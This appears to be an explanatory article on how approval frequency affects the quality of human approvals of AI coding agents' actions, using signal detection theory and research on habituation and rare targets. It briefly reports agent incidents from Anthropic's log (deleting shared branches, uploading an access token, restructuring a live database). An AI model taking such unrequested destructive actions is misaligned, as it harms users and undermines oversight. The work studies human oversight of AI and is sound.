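# How the number of approval requests affects the quality of human approvals

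## What makes an approval good, and why is the approval rate not enough?

An approval request pauses work until a person allows or denies a proposed action. For example, a banking app may hold an online card payment until the cardholder confirms it. Pharmacists answer the same kind of request when they release drug orders, as do engineers when they sign off colleagues' changes to a program. In each case, the person has to stop the few actions that would do harm and let the rest through without much delay.

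AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, now produce many of these requests. A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to prompt the developer for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans would default to an automatic approver, a model that allows or blocks each action in the person's place. Users can still switch back to prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies the controls that agent products offer and identifies approval as the only one that pauses the agent for a human decision.

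Developers who use these tools often speak of approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to approvals after handling many requests. The term does not explain why attention would drop. Testing whether more requests lead to worse decisions first requires a measure of decision quality.

### Right and wrong decisions

A bad request is one that a careful, informed reviewer would deny. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program) on a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to restructure a database in live use. The share of bad requests is the number of bad requests divided by the number of requests the person sees.

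Two rates describe the reviewer. The catch rate is the share of bad requests that the reviewer denies, and the false-denial rate is the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer denies. Engineers who test automatic approvers call the false-denial rate the false-positive rate. Instead of the catch rate, they use the false-negative rate, which is 100% minus the catch rate.

A catch rate means little without the false-denial rate because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) puts it, "rejecting everything would otherwise look like perfect detection." Some people do behave this way. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Of the players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe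 commands.

The false-denial rate also depends on which acceptable requests are counted. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) calculates it over "benign near misses", harmless requests that resemble attacks. A reviewer will probably deny more of those than of routine file edits, so a rate measured on one mix of requests does not apply to another.

People can disagree about whether a request is bad. One command in the game displayed a settings file in which some developers keep access keys and others keep nothing secret, and 45.9% of players approved it. The right answer depended on whether the file held keys, which the players could not check. In other fields the disagreement is about values. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, describes a hypothetical hiring system whose maker has set minimum selection rates for minority groups, and asks whether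 the employer's overseer has to accept that idea of fairness. Anyone who scores reviewers must decide the right answers to such cases beforehand or leave them out of the score.

Finally, both rates give every request equal weight, regardless of how much harm it could cause. A reviewer who stops nine trivial mistakes but approves the deletion of a customer database has a catch rate of 90%. When the possible harms differ widely, it makes sense to calculate a separate catch rate for requests that could cause severe harm.

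### Two reviewers who approve 93%

Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 requests, of which 70 are bad. The first denies exactly those 70. The second denies 70 at random, and only about 5 of those are bad. Both approve 93% of the requests, which is also the share of prompts that Anthropic reported its users accepting in Claude Code. The first reviewer has a catch rate of 100% and a false-denial rate of zero. The second has a catch rate and a false-denial rate of 7% each, and so lets about 65 bad actions go ahead and holds up about 65 acceptable ones.

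The reason is visible in the formula for the approval rate. With *b* for the share of bad requests,

approval rate = 1 − [*b* × catch rate + (1 − *b*) × false-denial rate].

The approval rate depends on what share of requests are bad, what share of those the reviewer catches, and what share of acceptable requests the reviewer wrongly denies. All three are unknown, and very different combinations give the same approval rate. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad requests and wrongly denies 2% of acceptable ones approves 92.5% of all requests if 7% are bad. If the agent improves and only 1% are bad, the same reviewer, working just as carefully, approves 97.2%.

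Anthropic later reported an approval rate of 97% and took it as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone cannot show this, because careful users who see very few bad requests would produce the same figure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that repeated approval, which designers of agents might read as growing trust, may equally come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. The study also notes that some tools let the user grant permission for a whole session. This removes later requests from the count, so the approval rate among the remaining requests can rise or fall without any change in the reviewer.

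The approval rate is more useful when the share of bad requests is known. A reviewer who denies 3% of requests when 7% are bad has caught at most three-sevenths (43%) of the bad ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly recommends comparing how often operators override a machine with how often the machine is measurably wrong. An operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing it. This comparison can identify a bad reviewer, but matching rates don't show that a reviewer is good, since the random reviewer above also denies exactly 7%.

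Measuring how often reviewers catch bad requests requires cases where the right answer is known. Ordinary records seldom contain enough of them, because a bad request that somebody approved may leave no trace. One solution is to plant bad requests as tests and block them from taking effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists such tests as evidence that human approval is real, along with the time reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure based on planted flaws, and reports that no one has yet run or published a comparable test of the people who work downstream of AI monitors at frontier AI companies.

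### Sensitivity and criterion

A catch rate can fall because the reviewer has become worse at telling bad requests from acceptable ones, or because the reviewer can tell them apart as well as before but has become more reluctant to deny. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Psychologists and statisticians developed it in the early 1950s to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the standard account.

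The theory assumes that evidence is noisy. Each request gives the reviewer some impression of how harmful it is. Bad requests seem more harmful on average, but impressions vary, so a few acceptable requests look alarming and a few bad ones look innocent. Plotting how often each strength of impression occurs gives two overlapping bell curves, one for acceptable requests and one, further to the right, for bad requests. The reviewer sets a cutoff and denies any request that seems more harmful than that.

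Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion is how much evidence of harm the reviewer needs before denying, and the measure *c* gives its position relative to the midpoint between the curves. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-denial rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-denial rate)]

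The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −2 for 2%. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of request apart. A positive *c* means the reviewer leans towards approving, and a negative *c* means they lean towards denying.

The earlier reviewer, with an 80% catch rate and 2% false denials, has a d′ of about 2.9 and a *c* of about 0.6, because z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.02) is −2.05. Suppose this person grows reluctant to interrupt the work, and the criterion shifts until false denials fall to 0.1%. If d′ stays the same, z(catch rate) is 2.90 − 3.09, or −0.19, and the catch rate drops to about 42%. The reviewer can recognise bad requests as well as before but now approves more than half of them.

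Percent correct, the measure most people would use first, mixes the two quantities. Wixted compares two hypothetical people in a face-memory test. One recognises 84% of the old faces and correctly rejects 84% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old. Their average scores are 84% and 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0, and they differ only in how readily they answer "old". The distortion can be worse with approvals. Someone who approves all 1,000 requests in the earlier example is right 93% of the time but catches none of the requests that should have been rejected.

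The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same width, which is often untrue of real data. They also don't work for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, where z has no finite value. The usual correction replaces a rate of 100% on N cases with (N − ½)/N, and a rate of 0% with ½/N. With this correction, the perfect reviewer from the earlier example has a d′ of about 5.7, and the random reviewer's d′ is still zero.

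### Why the two kinds of decline need different remedies

The table below shows different ways the reviewer in the worked example could get worse. All figures are calculated from the formulas above for 1,000 requests, 70 of them bad.

| What has happened | Catch rate | False-denial rate | d′ | c | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 2% | 2.9 | 0.6 | 92.5% |
| The criterion has risen | 42% | 0.1% | 2.9 | 1.6 | 96.9% |
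| Sensitivity has fallen | 42% | 2% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 95.2% |
| The reviewer approves every second request unread | 40% | 1% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 96.3% |

If the criterion has risen, the reviewer can return to an 80% catch rate just by denying more readily, but false denials will also return to 2%. Wixted lists instructions, incentives and the trade-off between speed and accuracy among the influences on where people set the criterion. An employer could therefore try to lower it by telling reviewers about bad requests they let through, or by no longer penalising them for delays.

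The same advice would work less well for a reviewer whose sensitivity has fallen. With a d′ of 1.9, that person would have to deny about 15% of acceptable requests to catch 80% of bad ones. Such a reviewer needs better evidence, or more time or attention to take it in. Sometimes the prompt doesn't include the necessary evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands and not their effects on files. A short command that runs an installation script looks routine, but the script may contain anything. Even a conscientious developer will have close to zero sensitivity to bad requests of this kind unless the prompt shows more.

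A higher criterion is also not necessarily a mistake. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard result that the best criterion depends on how likely a bad request is and how much harm each kind of error does, and that it rises as bad requests become rarer. In the example, with 7% of requests bad, the raised criterion would be the best choice only if a needless denial did about nine times as much harm as an approved bad request. That may be true of some trivial actions, but it is hardly true of commands that can destroy data.

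In the last row of the table, the reviewer judges half of the requests exactly as well as before and does not look at the others. The formulas give a lower sensitivity (d′) and a higher criterion (*c*), although neither change describes what the person is doing. In the row above it, *c* is also higher, even though the reviewer still denies the same 2% of acceptable requests, because *c* is measured from the midpoint between the curves and the midpoint has moved. An investigator who wants to know why a catch rate fell should therefore look at d′, *c*, both underlying rates, and how long people spent on each request.

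### The theory applied to the oversight of AI

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI in high-risk settings. It argues that the effective oversight laws and guidelines call for depends on whether people reliably detect the system's errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Sensitivity is how well a person detects errors, and response bias is the person's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. The theory applies directly to inaccurate outputs, but for unfair ones somebody must first choose a standard of fairness that determines which outputs count as errors. The paper also groups the influences on sensitivity and response bias by whether they belong to the task, the AI system or the person.

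The paper offers a conceptual framework, not measurements. The framework applies easily to approval requests, where a proposed action that should not go ahead takes the place of the faulty output. It can be used to ask whether the number of requests, or any other influence, changes sensitivity or response bias.

Comparing accuracy alone can miss a change in how people decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 online participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some received help in exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and in two of the three groups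 with recommendations this tendency grew between the training phase and the test. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but were no less prone to the shift. Each person judged only 20 word puzzles, and the experiment did not vary that number, so it provides no evidence about the effect of approval frequency.

### Four quantities that rise together

Approval frequency is the number of approval requests one person receives in a given time. When it changes, the total number of requests, the share that are bad, and the time available for each usually change too. Suppose a developer's agent asks only before it deletes files or uses the network. It makes ten requests an hour, and one in twenty is bad. The developer then switches to a setting that makes the agent ask before every command, sixty times an hour, and the additional requests are all harmless. After four hours,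 the developer has answered 240 requests instead of 40, and the share of bad requests has fallen from 5% to less than 1%. If the developer has ten minutes in each hour for approvals, the time available for each request has fallen from a minute to ten seconds.

If the catch rate falls, there are four possible explanations. More requests per hour interrupt the developer's own work more often. Having already answered many requests can cause tiredness or habituation, a weakening response to something seen repeatedly. A larger share of harmless requests gives the developer more reason to expect that the next one will be harmless. Under time pressure, the developer stops looking for evidence sooner. A rest might help with tiredness, and a longer deadline with time pressure, but neither would change what the developer expects to see. These quantities can also vary independently. A reviewer on a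 quiet night shift may answer two hundred requests without hurry, while another must answer thirty in ten minutes and then receives none for the rest of the day.

In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth makes a related distinction between having too much to verify and having too little to notice. Both problems can affect the same person on the same day, but they require almost opposite responses.

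Simulations of overworked reviewers usually assume in advance how requests affect the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred, and assumes that each referral uses up some of the person's attention. *Approve What, Exactly?* assumes that every prompt in a session makes the next approval more likely. Both describe their results as consequences of a model, not measurements of people, and neither can show whether the number of past requests is what makes approvals worse.

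In observations of people, too, possible causes often change together. In the browser game, players missed more threats towards the end of a session, when they had answered the most requests but were also running out of time, and scalex.dev acknowledges that either could be the cause.

A comparison within a study can help identify why accuracy falls, as a medical experiment by members of Langer's group shows. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart sounds with the help of an AI whose accuracy fell in four steps from 90% to zero. The participants' accuracy after seeing its advice fell from 81% to 58%. Tiredness could have explained the decline, because the steps always came in the same order and the AI was at its worst when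 participants had already judged the most cases. But half of the participants also judged each recording before seeing the AI's advice, and the accuracy of those first judgments did not fall significantly. This suggests that the bad advice caused the decline rather than the length of the session, although 40 heart sounds are a light load compared with a working day of several hundred requests.

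## Does seeing the same kind of request again and again dull attention?

A developer who has dismissed the same approval box fifty times may stop noticing the command inside it. This effect is called habituation, and researchers have measured it in responses to security warnings, consent dialogs and phone permission screens. These resemble approval requests in that the person must click before going on. None of the experiments below involved supervising an AI agent, so applying their results to agents is an inference.

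### How habituation works

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) uses a theory from the 1970s to explain why repetition dulls attention. When people first see something, the brain forms a mental model of it. The brain then compares whatever they see next with that model, automatically and without their awareness. If the two are similar, it suppresses the response and relies on the model. When this happens with a warning, the user reacts to the warning they remember and may miss that the text has changed.

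The response partly recovers after a pause, such as overnight, because habituation is a form of learning and people gradually forget it. Habituation also spreads to things that look alike, which psychologists call generalisation. A user can therefore be habituated to a warning they have never seen before because it resembles hundreds of harmless pop-ups they have seen.

Tiredness can also make people click carelessly, but it should weaken their response to familiar and unfamiliar requests alike. If people stop responding to a familiar dialog box but still respond fully to an unfamiliar one, tiredness is not the cause. Improvement after a rest doesn't show whether tiredness or repetition was the cause, because rest helps in both cases.

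Users may also decide, for good reasons, that a kind of request is not worth reading. That decision should change if the likelihood or severity of harm changes, but not if the request merely looks different. An experimenter can therefore test for habituation by changing only a request's appearance and seeing whether users start paying attention again.

### Attention measured directly

Many researchers attribute ignored warnings to habituation without measuring it. Vance and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier experiments on security warnings and judged that in seven of them, researchers had only inferred habituation from people ignoring the warnings. None of the 11 followed people over more than one session.

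Brain scans give more direct evidence. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with later viewings. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014), in another scanning study, found a steeper decline for security warnings than for pictures of ordinary software. They concluded that habituation results from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

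The 2018 study extended this to a working week. Fifteen people each lay in a scanner at the same time of day for five days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw each of 40 warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were "polymorphic", meaning their appearance changed from one viewing to the next through a red background, a warning symbol or an animation. The researchers also showed 20 new software pictures each day to separate habituation from tiredness.

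Attention fell both within each day and across the week. The average number of eye fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Each repetition within a day reduced the average by about a quarter of a fixation, for a total drop of about 0.76 between the first viewing and the fourth. By the next morning it had risen by 0.37, roughly half of that drop. Attention to the polymorphic warnings declined more slowly.

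This experiment controlled how often people saw each warning, but it measured only attention. The participants had nothing to allow or deny. The researchers acknowledge that people may look at a familiar warning for less time and still respond correctly because they recognise it.

### Three weeks of decisions

Their second experiment measured decisions. The researchers built an app store for Android phones and told 102 students that it had no connection with the study. On each of 15 weekdays, the students chose three apps from a new category, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions told students never to accept four permissions: charging purchases to their credit card, deleting their photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling their browsing data. The students had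 to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

The 102 students saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day. Of the 7,248 warnings, 2,695 (37%) listed a forbidden permission. For 55 students, the warning always looked the same, although the permissions in it changed from app to app. For the other 47, its appearance changed too.

Both groups began with a catch rate of 87%. After three weeks it had fallen to 55% among students who saw the unchanging design and to 76% among those who saw the changing one. In the study's statistical model, each warning that a student had already seen lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% with the unchanging design and about 1.2% with the changing one. The average student saw 71 warnings, enough to lower the modeled catch rate for the unchanging design from 89% to 54%. The odds of rejection were also roughly twice as high when a warning came after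 a break of at least a day, although that estimate is imprecise.

The students still remembered the rules and cared about them. In a survey after the third week, they rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones.

This does not establish that repeated requests lower the catch rate, because the researchers randomly assigned the appearance of the warnings but not their number. Every student saw warnings at a slow, steady rate, so the number of past warnings rose with the number of days in the study. Boredom with the task could explain some of the decline. So could experience, since installing a risky app harmed no student and many may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. The researchers reply that students who saw the changing design had the same harmless experience and kept rejecting most risky apps.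 That is a good argument that the design caused the 21-point gap between the groups, which differed only in how the warnings looked. But the catch rate also fell by 11 points among students who saw the changing design, and any of these causes might explain that decline.

The analysis also left out the safe apps, so there is no false-denial rate from which to calculate d′ or the criterion. Those measures would help separate students who had stopped reading, who would have lower sensitivity, from students who still read the warnings but had become more willing to take a chance, who would have a higher criterion. The slower decline with the changing design suggests that many had stopped reading, because a red background is no reason to take fewer risks.

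### Changing the number of repetitions

To measure the effect of repetition itself, an experimenter has to expose some people to more of it than others. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues arrived at this design in two steps.

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, first tested whether better dialogs could overcome habits people had formed over years of computer use. They hired online workers to review games. The third game's website showed a fake installation dialog, and for some workers the publisher's name read "Miicr0s0ft" instead of "Microsoft". Each worker saw only one dialog, so the number of exposures did not vary. They compared an ordinary dialog with versions that drew attention to the publisher's name. Some versions blocked the "install" button until the user had waited, moved the mouse across the name or typed it out. The best versions reduced the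 share of workers who took the less safe option by up to half.

In a further experiment, participants saw the same dialog many times before essential information appeared in a field that had been irrelevant until then. Vance and colleagues report that only 14% of users noticed the change immediately. People who saw the more effective designs were two to three times as likely to notice it as those who saw the ordinary dialog. But all participants saw many repetitions, so the experiment could not measure how much repetition had reduced their attention.

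Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, repeated the experiment and added groups that saw the dialog fewer times. With the ordinary dialog, heavier repetition cut the share of people who responded to the changed text to a third. Because the researchers set the number of repetitions, this is much stronger evidence that repetition causes the decline than any survey of users' complaints about pop-ups. Designs that only delayed the user helped, but some lost effectiveness with repetition. Two designs that forced the user to interact with the text itself showed no such loss.

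The experiment measured something close to correct decisions, since participants had to notice new text and act on it. But the setting was artificial, because participants knew the dialogs were part of the experiment, and someone who clicks through dozens of identical boxes in a few minutes has no reason to expect the next one to differ. The threefold drop shows how strong the effect can become in extreme conditions and does not estimate its size on an ordinary working day.

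### Requests that only look alike

A developer who sees few approval requests may still have dismissed thousands of similar dialog boxes. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether habituation to harmless notifications carries over to a security warning that people have never seen before.

In one experiment, 600 online workers sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, a notification reported the worker's score, and the worker had to click "continue". Each worker also saw a message that seemed to come from an outside website, such as a request to install a browser extension. Half of the workers saw it after their first picture, before any notification. The other half saw it after 15 pictures and 14 notifications. The messages also differed in how closely they resembled the notification.

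Workers who had already clicked through 14 notifications paid less attention to the security message, judging by their mouse movements and response times, and were more likely to click through it. The effect depended on how similar the message looked to the notifications. To test whether tiredness explained this, the researchers showed some workers a picture of a yellow duck instead of the message. Tired workers should have responded less to the duck as well, and the researchers rejected tiredness as the explanation based on the comparison. The experiment varied the number of earlier notifications and measured both attention and clicks, but covered only about five minutes of work.

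Böhme and Köpsell found signs of the same carry-over among ordinary users in an earlier field experiment, *Trained to accept?* (2010), which showed variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent. People consented more readily the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the long legal text that most users accept unread to install a program. The researchers suggest that years of such agreements had trained users to accept anything that looks like one.

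That is a plausible reading of a very large sample, but the experiment did not vary or record how many licence agreements anyone had seen. It measured clicks, which can't be scored as right or wrong because there is no correct answer to whether someone should consent to a privacy tool. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) later tested cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. It varied the notices' position, the number of choices and the emphasis on particular buttons, but not how many notices a visitor had already seen.

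### People who never read the request

Habituation can explain a loss of attention only if people paid attention at first. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the permission screens that Android phones then showed before every installation. In an online survey, 17.5% of 308 users said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install a coupon app on their own phones. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but did not look, and ten did not know that the screen listed any permissions.

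Three of the ten participants who knew about the permissions said they used to read them but had stopped. One participant gradually became less concerned about apps that track location because so many asked to do so. These accounts fit habituation, but they fit a reasoned decision to pay less attention equally well. The study observed people's behavior at one moment and did not vary their past exposure to permission requests.

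Poor understanding was a separate problem. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean. Those who said they read permissions did somewhat better than the others, but still answered only 30% of the questions correctly. Such users would have a low d′ even on the first request of the day, and sending them fewer requests would not raise it.

Repetition weakened people's response to the permission screens in these studies but did not remove it. One in five participants in the laboratory study could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. In the 2018 app-store experiment, students who saw the unchanging design were still rejecting more than half of the risky apps after three weeks.

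### When skipping the request makes sense

The security researcher Cormac Herley argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who ignore security advice are often being rational. Every user has to keep making a small effort to follow the advice, but only a few would ever have suffered the harm it prevents, so the total effort can easily exceed the total harm. Vance and colleagues accept that such conscious decisions are one reason warnings fail.

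Some invented numbers show how the argument applies to approvals. Suppose it takes 15 seconds to read a request properly, one request in 1,000 is bad, and careful reading catches 80% of the bad ones. Reading all 1,000 takes a little over four hours and prevents 0.8 bad actions on average, so it is worthwhile only if a bad action does more harm than losing about five hours of work. A developer whose agent can at worst spoil an afternoon's changes would do better to approve everything unread, but doing so would be reckless if the agent could delete a customer database.

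The argument works best when the person who reads the requests also bears the loss. A developer who saves four hours by not reading them may expose an employer, or the employer's customers, to a loss that the developer does not share. Skipping the reading can then be reasonable for the developer but bad for everyone else.

Habituation and reasoned neglect can also exist in the same person, and asking people why they ignored a warning does little to tell the two apart. In a laboratory study by Krol, Moroz and Sasse (2012), which Vance and colleagues include in their review, 81% of participants ignored a download warning. More than half of those said they did so because they came across warnings every day. Someone who had stopped noticing warnings and someone who had judged them worthless could both give that answer.

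The experiments with changing designs better separate habituation from a rational decision to stop reading. A new colour does not change the effort of reading a warning or the chance of harm, so a user who had rationally stopped reading should keep ignoring it. Yet changing the design preserved much of the students' catch rate. Herley's argument may explain why people let their attention lapse in the first place, but it cannot explain why changing the design helped.

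### What follows for requests that differ each time

Approval requests from AI agents seldom repeat word for word. An agent may ask to run a test, then to edit a file, then to download a package. This variety might seem to prevent people from habituating to the requests.

The app-store experiment is the best evidence against this. Its permission lists changed from app to app, but the catch rate still fell by 32 points when the frame around them stayed the same. *Harder to Ignore?* likewise found that people who had seen a dialog many times often missed new text inside it. A coding agent's approval boxes also show a changing line of text inside a fixed frame, with the buttons always in the same place. A developer who gets used to the frame could well stop reading the line.

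There is also reason to expect a weaker effect with agents. The students had no interest in the permission lists apart from the rule they were supposed to follow, whereas a developer may want to read a command to see whether the agent's work is going in the right direction. But an agent's request demands more once the developer has noticed it. As *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, the developer has to judge both what a command would do and whether it fits the task, while the students only had to spot one of four phrases they had learned. A design that makes people look at the text would restore their attention but might do little to help them judge the request.

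The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, far fewer than a developer whose agent asks before every command, and their catch rate still fell substantially. If the decline depends on the total number of similar requests a person has ever seen, then halving the approval frequency would delay it without preventing it. Because of overnight recovery, spacing requests out helps somewhat more than that, since it gives people more time to forget earlier requests. None of the experiments described here compared the same number of requests spread over an hour, a day and a month, so they don't show how much spacing helps.

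## What happens when almost every request is harmless?

If a team already requires human approval for its AI agent's most dangerous actions, any approval requests it adds will be for less risky actions, so the share of bad requests will fall. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 requests a week, of which 10 are bad. If the team adds 1,800 low-risk requests a week, of which only 2 are bad, the share drops from 5% to 0.6%.

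That change can lower the catch rate even if the reviewer reads every request and never tires. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimises total harm as

c = (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (harm of a false denial / harm of an approved bad request) ]

where *b* is again the share of bad requests and ln is the natural logarithm. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers approving a bad request 20 times as harmful as denying an acceptable one. When 5% of requests are bad, the best criterion catches 85% of the bad ones and denies 16% of the acceptable ones. When 0.6% are bad, it catches 48% and denies 2%. With the original 200 requests, one or two of the 10 bad actions go ahead, along with the 2 that the agent never asked about. With all 2,000 requests, about 6 of the 12 go ahead.

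Asking about more actions therefore let more harm through, even though the reviewer used the best single criterion for the full set of requests. The loss comes from applying one criterion to every request. A reviewer who could recognise the riskier kind at a glance could keep a lower criterion for it and catch as many harmful requests as before. These calculations assume an ideal reviewer. Most experiments on whether real people shift their criterion in the same way come from research on visual search.

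### Rare targets in visual search

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Each picture stayed on the screen until the person answered, so nobody missed a tool because it had disappeared. The difference remained in a check on whether people missed rare tools because they had less practice at finding them, with miss rates of 41% for rare tools and 11% for common ones.

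Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target. Wolfe's group repeated the experiment in 2007 with simulated X-rays of airport baggage. People missed 20% of the guns and knives when half of the bags contained one, and 46% when only 2% did. They also raised fewer false alarms at the lower prevalence, and their sensitivity, which is the ability to tell weapons from harmless objects, changed very little. They wanted more evidence before they reported a weapon.

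Later work supports that reading. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where about half of the cases contained a target with one where 1% to 30% did. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, which is a very large effect for psychology, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Larger differences in prevalence moved the criterion further. Professional screeners and radiologists shifted their criterion about as much as novices did.

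The true effect may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were also between 2% and 5%. Few were below 1%, though the share of harmful requests is probably that low in many approval systems.

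Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested expert readers of mammograms in their normal clinical work, where cancers are very rare. According to the news report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the experts missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where half of the cases had cancer. The clinic differs from a test session in other ways, such as interruptions and the consequences of a false alarm, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap.

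The other source is Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The study behind these figures, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, drew on millions of searches, but players chose to play, and some rare items may have been hard to see.

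The game suggests that the rarity of each kind of threat matters, as well as the overall share of bad requests. One in 50 of an agent's requests might be bad, usually because it would edit the wrong file. If only one in 10,000 tries to upload an access key, the reviewer may be good at catching wrong edits and still miss the upload.

Researchers have had limited success in undoing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was giving people short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback on whether each answer was right. This also raised false alarms, as would happen if people needed less evidence to report a target.

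Changing the question worked better. In three experiments with 125 adults in total, *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was there. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect. An approval tool could similarly show a batch of actions and ask which is riskiest, though this is an inference from visual search experiments.

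### What reviewers learn about their mistakes

As something gets rarer, people may become more or less reluctant to report it, depending on feedback.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people one coloured dot at a time and asked whether it was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of a range running from blue to purple. After that, without any announcement, only 10% did. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. The analysis covered 51 people. Once blue dots were rare, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more dots blue when they didn't, including some that they would earlier have called purple. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed either way. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results,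 except that people who had just done the task with feedback stayed cautious when the feedback stopped.

The researchers suggest that people adjust to whatever information they have. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying "blue". Without feedback, they notice only that they keep saying "not blue", and they compensate by widening their idea of blue. An earlier study by Levari's group found the same widening when people judged whether proposed scientific experiments were unethical, which is more like approving a request than naming a colour is.

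So without feedback, a reviewer who sees almost only harmless requests might start to deny slightly odd ones. The reversal is less consistent in more realistic tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on matching faces, spotting road hazards and identifying cancer cells. In these experiments, the low-prevalence effect appeared with feedback and disappeared without it, but did not clearly reverse.

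A developer who denies a harmless command finds out within seconds, because the agent stalls or asks again, but the damage from approving a harmful one may surface weeks later or never. By Lyu and colleagues' reasoning, learning about false denials but seldom about misses should push the developer's criterion towards approval. The experiments on dots and shapes did not test such one-sided feedback, but Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated reports of misses made people report rare cancers too readily. This shift in the opposite direction fits the idea that people adjust to the mistakes they hear about.

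### Long watches and the rate of events

The oldest research on rare signals concerns people who keep watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. In his experiments, published in 1948, people watched a clock-like pointer for an occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's 2025 review of the research since then, reports that detection was clearly worse after the first half-hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or information about their results reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

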